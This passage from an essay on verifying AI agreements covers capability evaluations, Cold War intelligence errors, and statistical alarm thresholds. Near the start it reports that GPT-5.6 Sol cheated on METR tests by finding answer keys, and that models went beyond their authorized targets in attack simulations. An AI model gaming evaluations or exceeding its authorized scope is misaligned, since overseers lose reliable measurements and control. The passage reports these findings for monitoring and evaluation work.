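| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. Its standard rule is reasonable for testing whether a model can do the task as set, because a model that finds the answer key hasn't done the work. But the rule may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, since finding flaws in a test environment is close to what a cyberattacker does.

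METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so its independent judgment rested partly on the developer's data. OpenAI also had the right to approve the post. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions as a result.

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives two scores reported on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models,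 because every developer gets the same harness. A monitor who wants to know what a state could do with Astra should look at the higher score, since the state would use the best software it had.

Tests of whether Astra stays within its instructions conflict even more sharply. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. In AISI's simulation the order was reversed, with Astra at 29.2 percent and Sol at 6.3 percent. Both results can be right, because AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as a readiness to leave the assigned target, so Sol may sometimes have tried and failed. But a government that had seen only one of the tests would have been wrong about which model did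 better on the other.

The strongest models are also hard to measure because they solve nearly everything in the test. Fitting the time-horizon curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies somewhere beyond them, and very different values fit the data almost equally well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR discarded Sol's cheating attempts, it lost the results of several long tasks, and the upper end of Sol's interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

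For Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from Opus 4.6 to estimate 87 hours. It also cited Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to tell a horizon of 40 hours from one of 87. A lower bound of 16 hours is enough for a monitor to confirm that a model exceeds an agreement's limit of 8 hours, but it is almost useless if the limit is 100 hours.

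Testers can add longer tasks, but these are hard to calibrate because a skilled person has to spend weeks on each one or estimate how long it would take. METR extended its tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results for public models and, in the rest of its title, describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Staff can judge abilities that a program can't score, but their opinions take longer to collect and are easier to dispute.

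### Models at work before release

All of these tests depend on someone outside the company having access to the model. Developers often use a model for months before that happens, and in 2026 Anthropic let METR study this period. Over 11 weeks, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models. One had finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The public learned of them on November 5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days later, but because METR used codenames, it is unclear whether that model is one of the three.

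Employees using Anthropic's most capable model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Test scores gave a more cautious picture, with the scores of Anthropic's models rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

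thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who thinks the acceleration shows up only when internal models are counted along with public ones. Its size is disputed. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Toby Ord attributes part of the jump to the unusually large training run behind Mythos and puts the speed-up at about 1.4 times. METR's own range is 1.3 to 3 times.

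Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason would also apply to a treaty, since a public finding about a rival's fast progress could help other states copy it.

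Even a developer with all the evidence can find it hard to say whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had said it would adopt stronger security and monitoring by the time AI doubled the pace of its progress. In August it reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. The statement accurately reflected that estimate, but the margin of error ran from 1.3 to 3, so nobody could know whether the true number was above or below 2.

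In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That judgment came just over 16 weeks after July 15. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed its threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

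## Past overestimates: the bomber gap, the missile gap and Iraq's aluminum tubes

Because capability tests come late, a government that wants to stop a forbidden model will usually have to act on inferences from chips and buildings. American intelligence agencies made similar inferences about Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s and about Iraq's nuclear program in 2002. Each time, they drew a badly wrong conclusion from real evidence. Outsiders can now use declassified estimates and official inquiries to follow the reasoning and find the steps that failed.

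### The bomber gap

In 1955 the Soviet air force flew its new heavy jet bomber, the Bison, at a display in Moscow. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft apparently passed the reviewing stand more than once in different formations, and Western observers believed they had seen at least 20. No air force has all its planes ready to fly at once, so analysts assumed the Soviet Union might own up to 40. The ten were probably every Bison in existence. Arms Control Wonk (2012) instead describes ten bombers of two types passing six times.

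To forecast from sightings, analysts needed a production rate. The CIA's *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc* (1956) based its method on the American aircraft industry's experience since the Second World War. Factories build a new model faster as their workers learn, so analysts assumed that Soviet output would rise along a similar curve. The memo lists 27 Bisons built by the end of 1955 and another 29 in the first half of 1956. A footnote adds that, according to evidence received too late to include, the factory had possibly built fewer than ten in those six months, for a total of about 35 at most.

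Other analysts estimated the size of the factory. CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1957) relies on German aerial photographs from 1942, interviews with former prisoners of war and recent photographs taken from the ground. It puts the Bison plant's floor space at 2.8 million square feet or more, which made it one of the five largest Soviet aircraft plants. The analysts did not know the purpose of three new buildings, but they tentatively linked two of them to the Bison because reports of their construction and of Bison production had begun at about the same time. They did not try to forecast output, and floor space would have been a poor guide to it. In 1960 the plant built slightly fewer than two Bisons a month despite its size, according to a later CIA report.

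The largest inference in the forecast was a guess about what Soviet leaders wanted. In the foreword to a March 1956 estimate, reprinted in the CIA's history, the analysts admit that their evidence was incomplete and that they relied on judgments about how Soviet leaders would see their own needs. They assumed that Moscow would depend mainly on aircraft to deliver nuclear weapons and would put substantial effort into long-range bombers. They also listed ways they could be wrong, including a Soviet decision to concentrate on missiles, which is roughly what happened.

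| When the agencies made the estimate | Soviet heavy bombers |
|---|---|
| 1954, before the display | About 100 jets by mid-1959 |
| 1956 | About 800 by mid-1960 |
| 1957 | 400 to 600 in 1960, including tankers |
| 1958 | 100 to 200 in 1960, including tankers |
| Largest force the Soviet Union ever had | 150, plus 50 tankers |

The final row comes from *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the former CIA estimator Raymond Garthoff. The forecast analysts made before the air display was far more accurate than the one they made after it.

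The correction began with the U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* describes eight flights behind the Iron Curtain between June 20 and July 10, 1956. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers, but the photographs showed none at any of the nine bomber bases they covered. The White House used this evidence to refuse the Air Force extra B-52 bombers.

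The CIA's account says the photographs ended the controversy, but they quickly corrected only the count of existing aircraft. The forecast lasted much longer, because photographs of empty runways in 1956 could not show what factories would build by 1960. Ten months after the flights, the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) reported 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, the other Soviet heavy bomber, in operational units. The agencies had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears for that summer. The memo acknowledged that the forecast of 800 heavy bombers was now in doubt but advised against correcting it before the next annual estimate.

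The services still disagreed about that estimate. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son, notes that the Air Force wanted the 400 to 600 to cover bombers alone, the Army and the Joint Staff thought the figures were too high, and the Navy accepted only the lower end. The forecast did not come close to the truth until 1958.

In November 1956 the CIA began giving out lower Bison figures, which were harder to believe because the agency could not say that they came from the U-2. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to win funding, or that the White House had ordered the lower ones to save money. The false alarm also affected American production plans. Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown* reports that Defense Secretary Charles Wilson had called for raising the B-52 goal from 17 a month to 20. The following year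 he cut it to 15 and said that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Before then, American analysts had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff considers roughly accurate. Afterward, in what he calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", they moved the date to 1958 or 1959 and forecast a rapid buildup.

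| Estimate | ICBM launchers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | 209 at most |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | About 209 |
| June 1961, Air Force alone | Up to 1,150 by mid-1965 | About 209 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 already in place | 4 |

The first four forecasts are the upper ends of ranges, and the actual numbers come from Garthoff. By his account, the Air Force's forecasts were the least accurate, followed closely by those of the State Department and Joint Chiefs intelligence staffs. The CIA's forecasts were in the upper middle, and the Army's and Navy's were much lower and more accurate.

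The agencies disagreed partly because they interpreted a long pause in Soviet ICBM tests in 1958 and 1959 differently. The Air Force thought it meant the missile worked and the Soviet Union was already deploying it, whereas the CIA, Army and Navy thought engineers were dealing with unsolved problems. The second interpretation was right, but nobody could prove it at the time.

No one could find the ICBM factory either. A CIA (1960) paper from April lists Sverdlovsk and Kuybyshev as the most suspect locations for ICBM production. The evidence pointed to a particular plant in Sverdlovsk but not in Kuybyshev.

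Without evidence of production, analysts considered what the Soviet Union might choose to do. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* sets out three possible missile programs, A, B and C. Under program B, the Soviet Union would very likely be able to cripple most American bomber bases in a first strike by about mid-1961. Under A, it would reach that point late in the year. The much smaller C could devastate the main American cities sometime in 1961 but posed less of a threat to the bases. Another State Department *National Intelligence Estimate* says a crucial question was whether Soviet leaders would think a rapid deployment by 1961 feasible. Measurements of factories or test ranges could not settle that question.

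The public debate left out most of this doubt. *What was the Missile Gap?*, a CIA summary, explains that the supposed gap came from comparing planned American missiles with prospective Soviet ones. Yet *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* describes press reports during the 1960 election campaign that the Soviet Union already had hundreds of launchers in operation.

Photographs from Corona, the first American spy satellites, began arriving in August 1960, and they covered far more ground than the U-2 had. By September 1961 the agencies' estimates of launchers in place still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memo in the State Department archive. Later that month they put the number at 10 to 25 in a new estimate, which the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented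 and held to about 50.

Analysts believed the new evidence gave them good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBM sites were most likely. They had found five confirmed or possible sites, only three of which they had previously suspected, and had found that many other suspected areas were empty. They set the top of the range at 25 to allow for sites they had not seen, so even the corrected figure was several times too high.

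The September estimate also distinguishes the Soviet Union's capacity to build missiles from its decision to build them. The analysts concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first-generation missiles and to speed up development of a smaller one. They thought the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963, but that would require a large site-construction program, which they expected to detect. The earlier forecasts had described what the Soviet Union could do if it built at full speed, and readers took them as descriptions of what it was doing.

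### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminum alloy. Each tube was 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters across, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick. The agencies knew these specifications but argued for the next two years about what the tubes were for.

CIA analysts believed Iraq wanted the aluminum tubes as rotors, the spinning cylinders inside uranium centrifuges. They argued that the tubes' dimensions resembled those of a 1950s centrifuge design, and that the alloy was too expensive and the manufacturing tolerances too tight for ordinary weapons. Army specialists in conventional weapons supported the CIA's view, judging the tubes a poor choice for rockets.

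The government's centrifuge experts, who worked for the Department of Energy, disagreed that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. The walls were about three times as thick as the old centrifuge design needed, and Iraq had worked on better rotors before 1991. The tubes also matched the ones Iraq used for the Nasser 81, an artillery rocket copied from an Italian model. IAEA inspectors had seen tubes of that alloy and size in Iraq in the 1990s.

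In October 2002 the agencies issued a joint estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, in which most judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. They calculated that a few tens of thousands of centrifuges with tubes of this size could make enough uranium for a couple of bombs a year. If Iraq could not get the material abroad, they expected a first weapon between 2007 and 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the whole judgment and thought the tubes were most likely for rockets. The Energy Department agreed, based on other evidence, that the program had restarted, but thought the tubes were probably not part of it.

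In March 2003, shortly before the American invasion, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the aluminum tubes for anything but rockets. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons program.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that the information available before the war indicated that the tubes were for rockets, and that the agencies had been wrong to say the tubes exceeded what a rocket needs. It also criticized layering, in which analysts built new judgments on older ones without carrying over their uncertainty.

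In March 2005, the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that the judgment about Iraq's nuclear program had rested chiefly on the tubes, and that the Army's specialists had missed that an American rocket, the Mark 66, used the same alloy. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. The analysts had gone wrong largely on their own, because they had come to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons program instead of proof that it had one.

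### Shared errors and checks against them

Several errors recur in these cases, and an AI analyst can check for each of them before raising an alarm.

The tube analysts considered only one use of a dual-use input. They asked whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and after some machining the tubes probably could have. It would have been more useful to ask rocket designers how well the tubes suited a rocket. An AI analyst who suspects that a new data hall is meant for forbidden training can write down the best innocent explanation, perhaps a service with millions of users, and ask an engineer who builds such services what the hall would look like. A detail that fits both explanations equally well, such as the size of the building, doesn't help the analyst choose between them. Very fast connections between all the machines would be some evidence of training.

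Analysts inflated the bomber and missile forecasts by treating what the Soviet Union could build as what it intended to build. An analyst can guard against this by separately estimating the most an owner could build or train and what the evidence shows it has committed to. A data center's power and cooling determine the maximum, and the delivery of its chips is evidence of commitment. The analyst should also write down what outside observers would see if the owner decided to go ahead, as the September 1961 team did with launch sites.

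In the bomber gap, analysts mistook correlated sources for independent ones. The second formation over Moscow looked like additional bombers but was the same aircraft. The CIA and the other agencies then accepted the Air Force's projections, so their agreement added little evidence. Analysts can find such overlaps by tracing each report back to whoever first observed the fact and counting observers instead of reports. Published estimates of smuggled chips in China need this check because they share a starting point.

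An adversary can exploit the same weakness. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* examines five important American estimates, including the one for heavy bombers, and treats each separately because each rested on its own body of evidence. Analysts assessing a data center can similarly ask which single faked fact, such as a false tenant or a row of idle chillers, would invalidate their whole argument.

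**The public summary obscured the dissent.** Days after the secret estimate on Iraq, the CIA published a short version. It wrote that "all intelligence experts agree" that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons and that the tubes could be used in centrifuges. The CIA mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the government's own centrifuge experts. An AI monitoring body can require every summary, however short, to give the full range of estimates and each dissenter's name, expertise and reasoning. Readers need the reasoning because dissenters can also be wrong, as the Air Force was in September 1961.

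**Institutional incentives** are harder to check because they can bias estimates without anyone lying. The Air Force wanted bombers and missiles, and it gave the highest estimates of Soviet numbers of both. According to Garthoff, analysts also had a more respectable reason to lean toward the worst plausible case. They thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to more defense than necessary. People who estimate a rival's computing power may have similar stakes if they work for a developer that wants fewer restrictions at home or a chip maker that wants to keep exporting.

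One remedy for overestimates is to ask for line-by-line support for the figures. In January 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his armed forces had 3,624,000 men, while the American estimate was 4,325,000. CIA Director Allen Dulles ordered a new study in which the CIA pressed each service to justify its part of the American total, and in many cases the service could not. The study concluded that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct". A rival's declaration can be more accurate than an outside estimate, and monitors should test both with equal care.

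After the air display, and again after Sputnik, analysts replaced a fairly good forecast with a much worse one. Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not how many it would build. When a rival unveils a surprising model or a huge building site, an analyst can also go back to the last forecast made before the news and check which part of it the event disproves.

These checks have to happen before anyone raises the alarm. The bomber forecast took about three years to correct, and the missile forecast took nearly four. At that pace, a correction in the earlier 28-month example would come after the model was finished.

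### When analysts guessed too low

The same agencies also made serious underestimates, and an analyst who learned only from the three famous overestimates might become too slow to warn. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Weapons and Warfare, a military-history site, reports that American intelligence had expected it to take another three years. A CIA estimate from July 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest.

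After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was much larger than Western governments had believed. Part of it used calutrons, large magnetic machines that separate uranium isotopes. The United States had enriched uranium with them in the Second World War and later abandoned them as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for them. Monitors of an AI agreement could make the same mistake by watching for one giant training site while a state used several small runs or a method that others had abandoned. The underestimate also contributed to the later false alarm. According to the Silberman-Robb commission, analysts who had underestimated Iraq before 1991 were determined not to do so again.

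During the missile gap, analysts overestimated Soviet intercontinental missiles but underestimated shorter-range ones. In early 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. They raised the expected peak to 350–450 in September 1961 and to 550–650 in July 1962. The number of launchers eventually reached 709. Analysts had also forecast that Soviet medium bombers would level off at about 700 in 1958, but by 1960 there were more than twice as many.

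Analysts made both errors because they judged Soviet needs by American ones, a habit called mirror-imaging. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes how they presumed that the Soviet Union, which had little experience of long-range bombing, would follow the American lead and build a large intercontinental fleet. Soviet leaders worried more about American and NATO forces close to their borders, so they bought weapons for Europe first. Mirror-imaging led the analysts to focus on the weapons their own side valued, so it did not raise every estimate. An AI analyst who assumes that a rival will copy the leading American developers could likewise overestimate the rival's largest data centers and overlook its work on smaller, cheaper models.

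The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made the best-known case that American analysts had underestimated the Soviet Union. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared the Defense Department's forecasts from the 1960s with the numbers of missiles, submarines and bombers the Soviets later deployed. The high end of the forecast exceeded the actual number in only nine of 51 cases, and the low end never did. Wohlstetter concluded that constant American exaggeration was a myth.

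Declassified ICBM figures support him on the main point. A later estimate in the State Department archive forecast 250 to 350 Soviet launchers for mid-1965, a little more than the actual force of about 209. But by October 1972 the force had grown to 1,527, according to a declassified estimate posted by The Black Vault.

Wohlstetter's critics, among them Michael Nacht, replied that his result depended on the years and weapons he had chosen. A series that starts in 1962 leaves out the missile gap, and analysts who had just been embarrassed by forecasts that were too high had good reason to be cautious. Counting launchers also ignores other kinds of weapons, for which the forecasts could be too high. The criticism is fair, but the forecasts Wohlstetter examined were still too low. It shows that analysts can err in opposite directions within a few years, partly because they are reacting to their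 last mistake.

The forecasts may also have affected the outcome. Garthoff points out that American estimators rarely considered that Soviet programs might be reactions to American ones. In interviews described in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former officials said Moscow had sought more ICBMs because it believed Washington wanted to keep its lead. If belief in a missile gap led the United States to build more missiles, it may have contributed to the later Soviet buildup.

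### What famous cases can show about error rates

Famous cases cannot show how often warnings are false. Historians remember the bomber gap because it caused a public outcry and changed budgets. Garthoff also lists less famous errors from the 1950s. Analysts underestimated Soviet military spending, early manpower, medium bombers and uranium, and overestimated submarines, aircraft carriers, fighters, later manpower and the first nuclear stockpile. This list is much more balanced than the famous cases, and he thinks none of these errors had an important influence on national policy. Because the list includes only errors, calculating a rate would also require the estimates that turned out right, such as the early forecast that the first Soviet ICBMs would be ready in 1960 or 1961.

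Suppose analysts made 200 forecasts, of which 180 were right, ten were too high and ten were too low. If five of the high ones and one of the low ones became famous, someone who knew only those six from history books would think that analysts nearly always exaggerate.

Even a single case can be difficult to label. The Air Force forecast up to 1,450 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1966, and the Soviet Union reached that number in 1971. Someone asking whether the Soviet Union would build a very large force could call this a good forecast, but for a government deciding when to respond it was a false alarm, because it was five years too early.

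The cases show how large an error can become when every step of an estimate errs in the same direction, as with a forecast of up to 500 launchers when there turned out to be four. The errors had specific causes that a reviewer could have looked for at the time. A body monitoring AI could also record each forecast it makes about a site, with its date, range and dissents, and check it when the site opens. Large data centers take only a few years to build, so it could begin to measure its rates of false alarms and misses within that time.

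## Setting the level of evidence that triggers an alarm

A monitoring body has to decide how strong the evidence must be before it raises an alarm. If it requires stronger evidence, it will accuse fewer innocent states, but it will miss more violations and detect the others later. The right level depends on how common violations are, how strongly each sign indicates one, and how much harm false alarms and missed violations do. A designer can roughly estimate all three.

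### One threshold, two kinds of error

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar, where an operator had to decide whether a faint mark on a screen was an aircraft or interference. How often the operator was wrong depended on how different the two looked and on the threshold, meaning how strong a mark had to be before the operator reported it.

Suppose analysts score every suspicious data center, and innocent sites average 50 points while violating sites average 70. Scores in each group follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of sites within 10 points of their group's average.

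| Evidence | Alarm at | Innocent sites that set off the alarm | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 points | 50% | 2% |
| Ordinary | 60 points | 16% | 16% |
| Ordinary | 70 points | 2% | 50% |
| Better: violating sites average 80 | 65 points | 7% | 7% |

With ordinary evidence, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The last row has fewer of both because better evidence, such as purchase records or an inspector's visit, makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

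American tornado forecasters have made this trade-off. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that their false alarm rate fell while they missed more storms and gave people less time to take cover. Harold Brooks of the National Severe Storms Laboratory explained that the forecasters' skill had not changed and that they were using "a higher threshold for warning". If a treaty body's false alarms fall, governments should check whether it is also missing more violations before they credit its analysts.

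Waiting for more evidence also leaves less time to act on a warning. Earthquake alerts are an extreme case. According to Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings*, alerts may have to go out before anyone knows how strong the earthquake will be to give people time to take cover.

### Adding up signs that arrive over time

Signs of a violation usually arrive over months, and three slightly odd months in a row mean more than one. Statisticians call the problem of spotting such a change soon after it happens quickest detection. The classic method is the cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for use in industrial quality control:

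S<sub>n</sub> = max(0, S<sub>n−1</sub> + log LR<sub>n</sub>)

S<sub>n</sub> is the running score after n observations. It starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen level, h. LR<sub>n</sub> is the likelihood ratio of the latest observation, or how many times more probable that observation is if a violation has begun than if none has. The logarithm of LR<sub>n</sub> is positive when the observation points toward a violation and negative when it points away. Because the score can't fall below zero, a state can't use years of good behavior to offset later evidence.

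Suppose monitors check a declared data center every month for electricity use that its declared work doesn't explain. They find a discrepancy in one month out of seven if the owner complies and in four out of seven if it cheats. A discrepancy then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a quiet month has a ratio of one-half (3/7 divided by 6/7). With logarithms to base 2, a discrepancy adds two points to the score and a quiet month subtracts one, though the score never falls below zero. If discrepancies appear in months two, four, five and seven, the score runs 0, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6. A monitor with the threshold h set at 4 raises the alarm in month five, and one with h set at 6 raises it in month seven.

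The next table gives the averages for these invented figures, assuming that the score is at zero when cheating begins.

| Alarm level, h | Time between false alarms at a site that complies | Delay in noticing a site that cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 1.8 months |
| 4 | 51 months | 4.6 months |
| 6 | 250 months | 7.4 months |

Raising the alarm level h by two points adds less than three months of delay and makes false alarms five to seven times rarer. The delay is worth accepting during a two-year construction project. But if the developer trains on chips it already has and the run takes four months, a monitor who sets h at 4 will, on average, notice only after the run is over.

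False alarms also increase with the number of sites. If each site produces one every 250 months, a body that watches 100 sites would have one every two and a half months. At level 4, it would have about two a month.

Statisticians have proved that no other test with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that analysts know how often each occurs with and without a violation. Monitors of an AI agreement would have to estimate those frequencies, and one month's unexplained electricity use often has the same cause as the next month's. Monitors should therefore treat the alarm level as a starting point and adjust it once they have a record of real alarms.

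### Why a good sign can still be weak evidence

To decide what to do about a sign, governments need the probability of a violation given that they have seen it. That probability depends on the base rate, which is how common violations are among cases of the same kind. The starting estimate is called the prior. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

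Suppose 5 percent of suspicious cases are violations, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. Analysts then see a large construction project, which occurs in 80 percent of violations and 20 percent of innocent cases. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds of a violation rise to 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17 percent.

A second sign is an order for the very fast networking equipment that links thousands of chips for one job, which occurs in 70 percent of violations and 10 percent of innocent cases. Finally, inspectors test a saved copy of the model for a forbidden ability. The model shows the ability in 50 percent of violations and 1 percent of innocent cases, a ratio of 50. All these rates are invented. The table starts with 1,000 cases and counts how many show every sign up to each stage.

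| Evidence so far | Violations | Innocent cases | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Construction | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Construction and network order | 28 | 19 | 60% |
| Both, and a passed capability test | 14 | 0.2 | 99% |

Although the construction sign appears in 80 percent of violations, a site that shows it is much less than 80 percent likely to be a violation. Innocent sites are so common that even the small share showing the sign outnumbers the violations.

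The prior also depends on how a case came to the analysts' attention. If they scan 1,000 data centers and one is a violator, the same construction sign will flag about 200 innocent sites, and each flagged site will have a 0.4 percent chance of being the violator. An informant's tip about a particular site would justify a much higher prior. Analysts who use a 5 percent prior for both will raise far too many alarms from the scan.

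The 60 percent figure assumes that the two signs are independent, but companies that build large innocent sites may also buy fast networks. Suppose the order appears in 35 percent of the innocent cases that already show construction, instead of 10 percent. The second sign's ratio then falls from 7 to 2, and about 66 innocent cases remain along with the 28 violations.

| Relation between the two signs | Ratio of the second sign | Probability after both | After the test as well |
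|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7 | 60% | 99% |
| Partly overlapping | 2 | 30% | 95% |
| One fact reported twice | 1 | 17% | 91% |

A moderate overlap thus halves the probability. In the last row, the second agency has repeated the first one's satellite picture, much as observers in Moscow counted the same bombers twice. The capability test makes up for most of the error, but governments that have to decide before the test can't rely on that.

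### When acting beats waiting

Let p be the probability of a violation. B is the benefit of acting if there is a violation, and C is the cost of acting if there is none, both compared with doing nothing. The average gain from acting is:

p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive when:

p > C / (B + C)

Governments should act even on a low probability of a threat when a false alarm would do little harm and a successful response would bring a large benefit. That benefit shrinks with delay, because an inspection during construction can stop a project, while one after training can at best limit the damage.

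Suppose a needless inspection does 1 unit of harm, while a justified one brings 19 units of benefit if done early and 2 if done late. Suppose also that a severe measure, such as cutting off all trade in chips, does 30 units of harm if it is a mistake and, if justified, brings 20 units of benefit early and 2 late.

| Response | C | B | Act above | Average gain at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection, early | 1 | 19 | 5% | +2.5 |
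| Inspection, late | 1 | 2 | 33% | −0.5 |
| Severe measure, early | 30 | 20 | 60% | −21.3 |
| Severe measure, late | 30 | 2 | 94% | −24.4 |

At 17 percent, an early inspection is worthwhile even though five out of six such inspections will find nothing. It also beats waiting. If waiting brought perfect proof, governments would avoid every needless inspection, but a late inspection would be worth only 2 units in 17 percent of cases, or 0.35 on average, against 2.5 for acting now. In general, acting now beats waiting for perfect proof when:

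p > C / (B<sub>early</sub> − B<sub>late</sub> + C)

With these figures, the inspection threshold is 1/18, or about 6 percent. Governments need less evidence to act early when they would lose more value by waiting.

The severe measure would do far more harm than good at a probability of 17 percent. At 60 percent it almost exactly breaks even, but if the two signs overlap and the true probability is 30 percent, it loses 15 units on average. Once a capability test raises the probability to 99 percent, the measure's late threshold of 94 percent is met, but the measure gains only about 1.6 units. Governments that fear a severe mistake therefore have a reason to send inspectors early, because an inspection can supply better evidence before the severe measure has lost its value. They will also have options between inspection and the severe measure.

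*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the same choice more fully. An analyst must decide whether to alert a leader now or wait to learn more, given how long a response takes and the signs seen so far, some of which may be correlated. The paper adds that the analyst must also judge what the leader cares about, because the leader sets B and C.

### How states act on noisy signs of a weapons program

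Political scientists have studied similar decisions about nuclear weapons. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state that can invest in a nuclear program and another that sees the program's progress only imperfectly. Without a deal, the second state watches and attacks only when the bomb seems imminent. Chance determines when the program advances and when the second state finds out, so the second state is sometimes surprised by a finished bomb and sometimes attacks by mistake.

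*Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, in Chicago Policy Review, describes a study of 219 past cases. The chance of a preventive attack was about 6 percent when intelligence estimated that a country was less than four years from a bomb, and 1.9 percent when it was further away. Leaders were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the first group. There were very few actual attacks, at most about 13, so the figures for consideration are probably better evidence that leaders respond to how close a program seems.

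Waiting until the last moment makes sense when an attack takes days, but not when the response takes longer than the training run, as in the earlier 28-month example.

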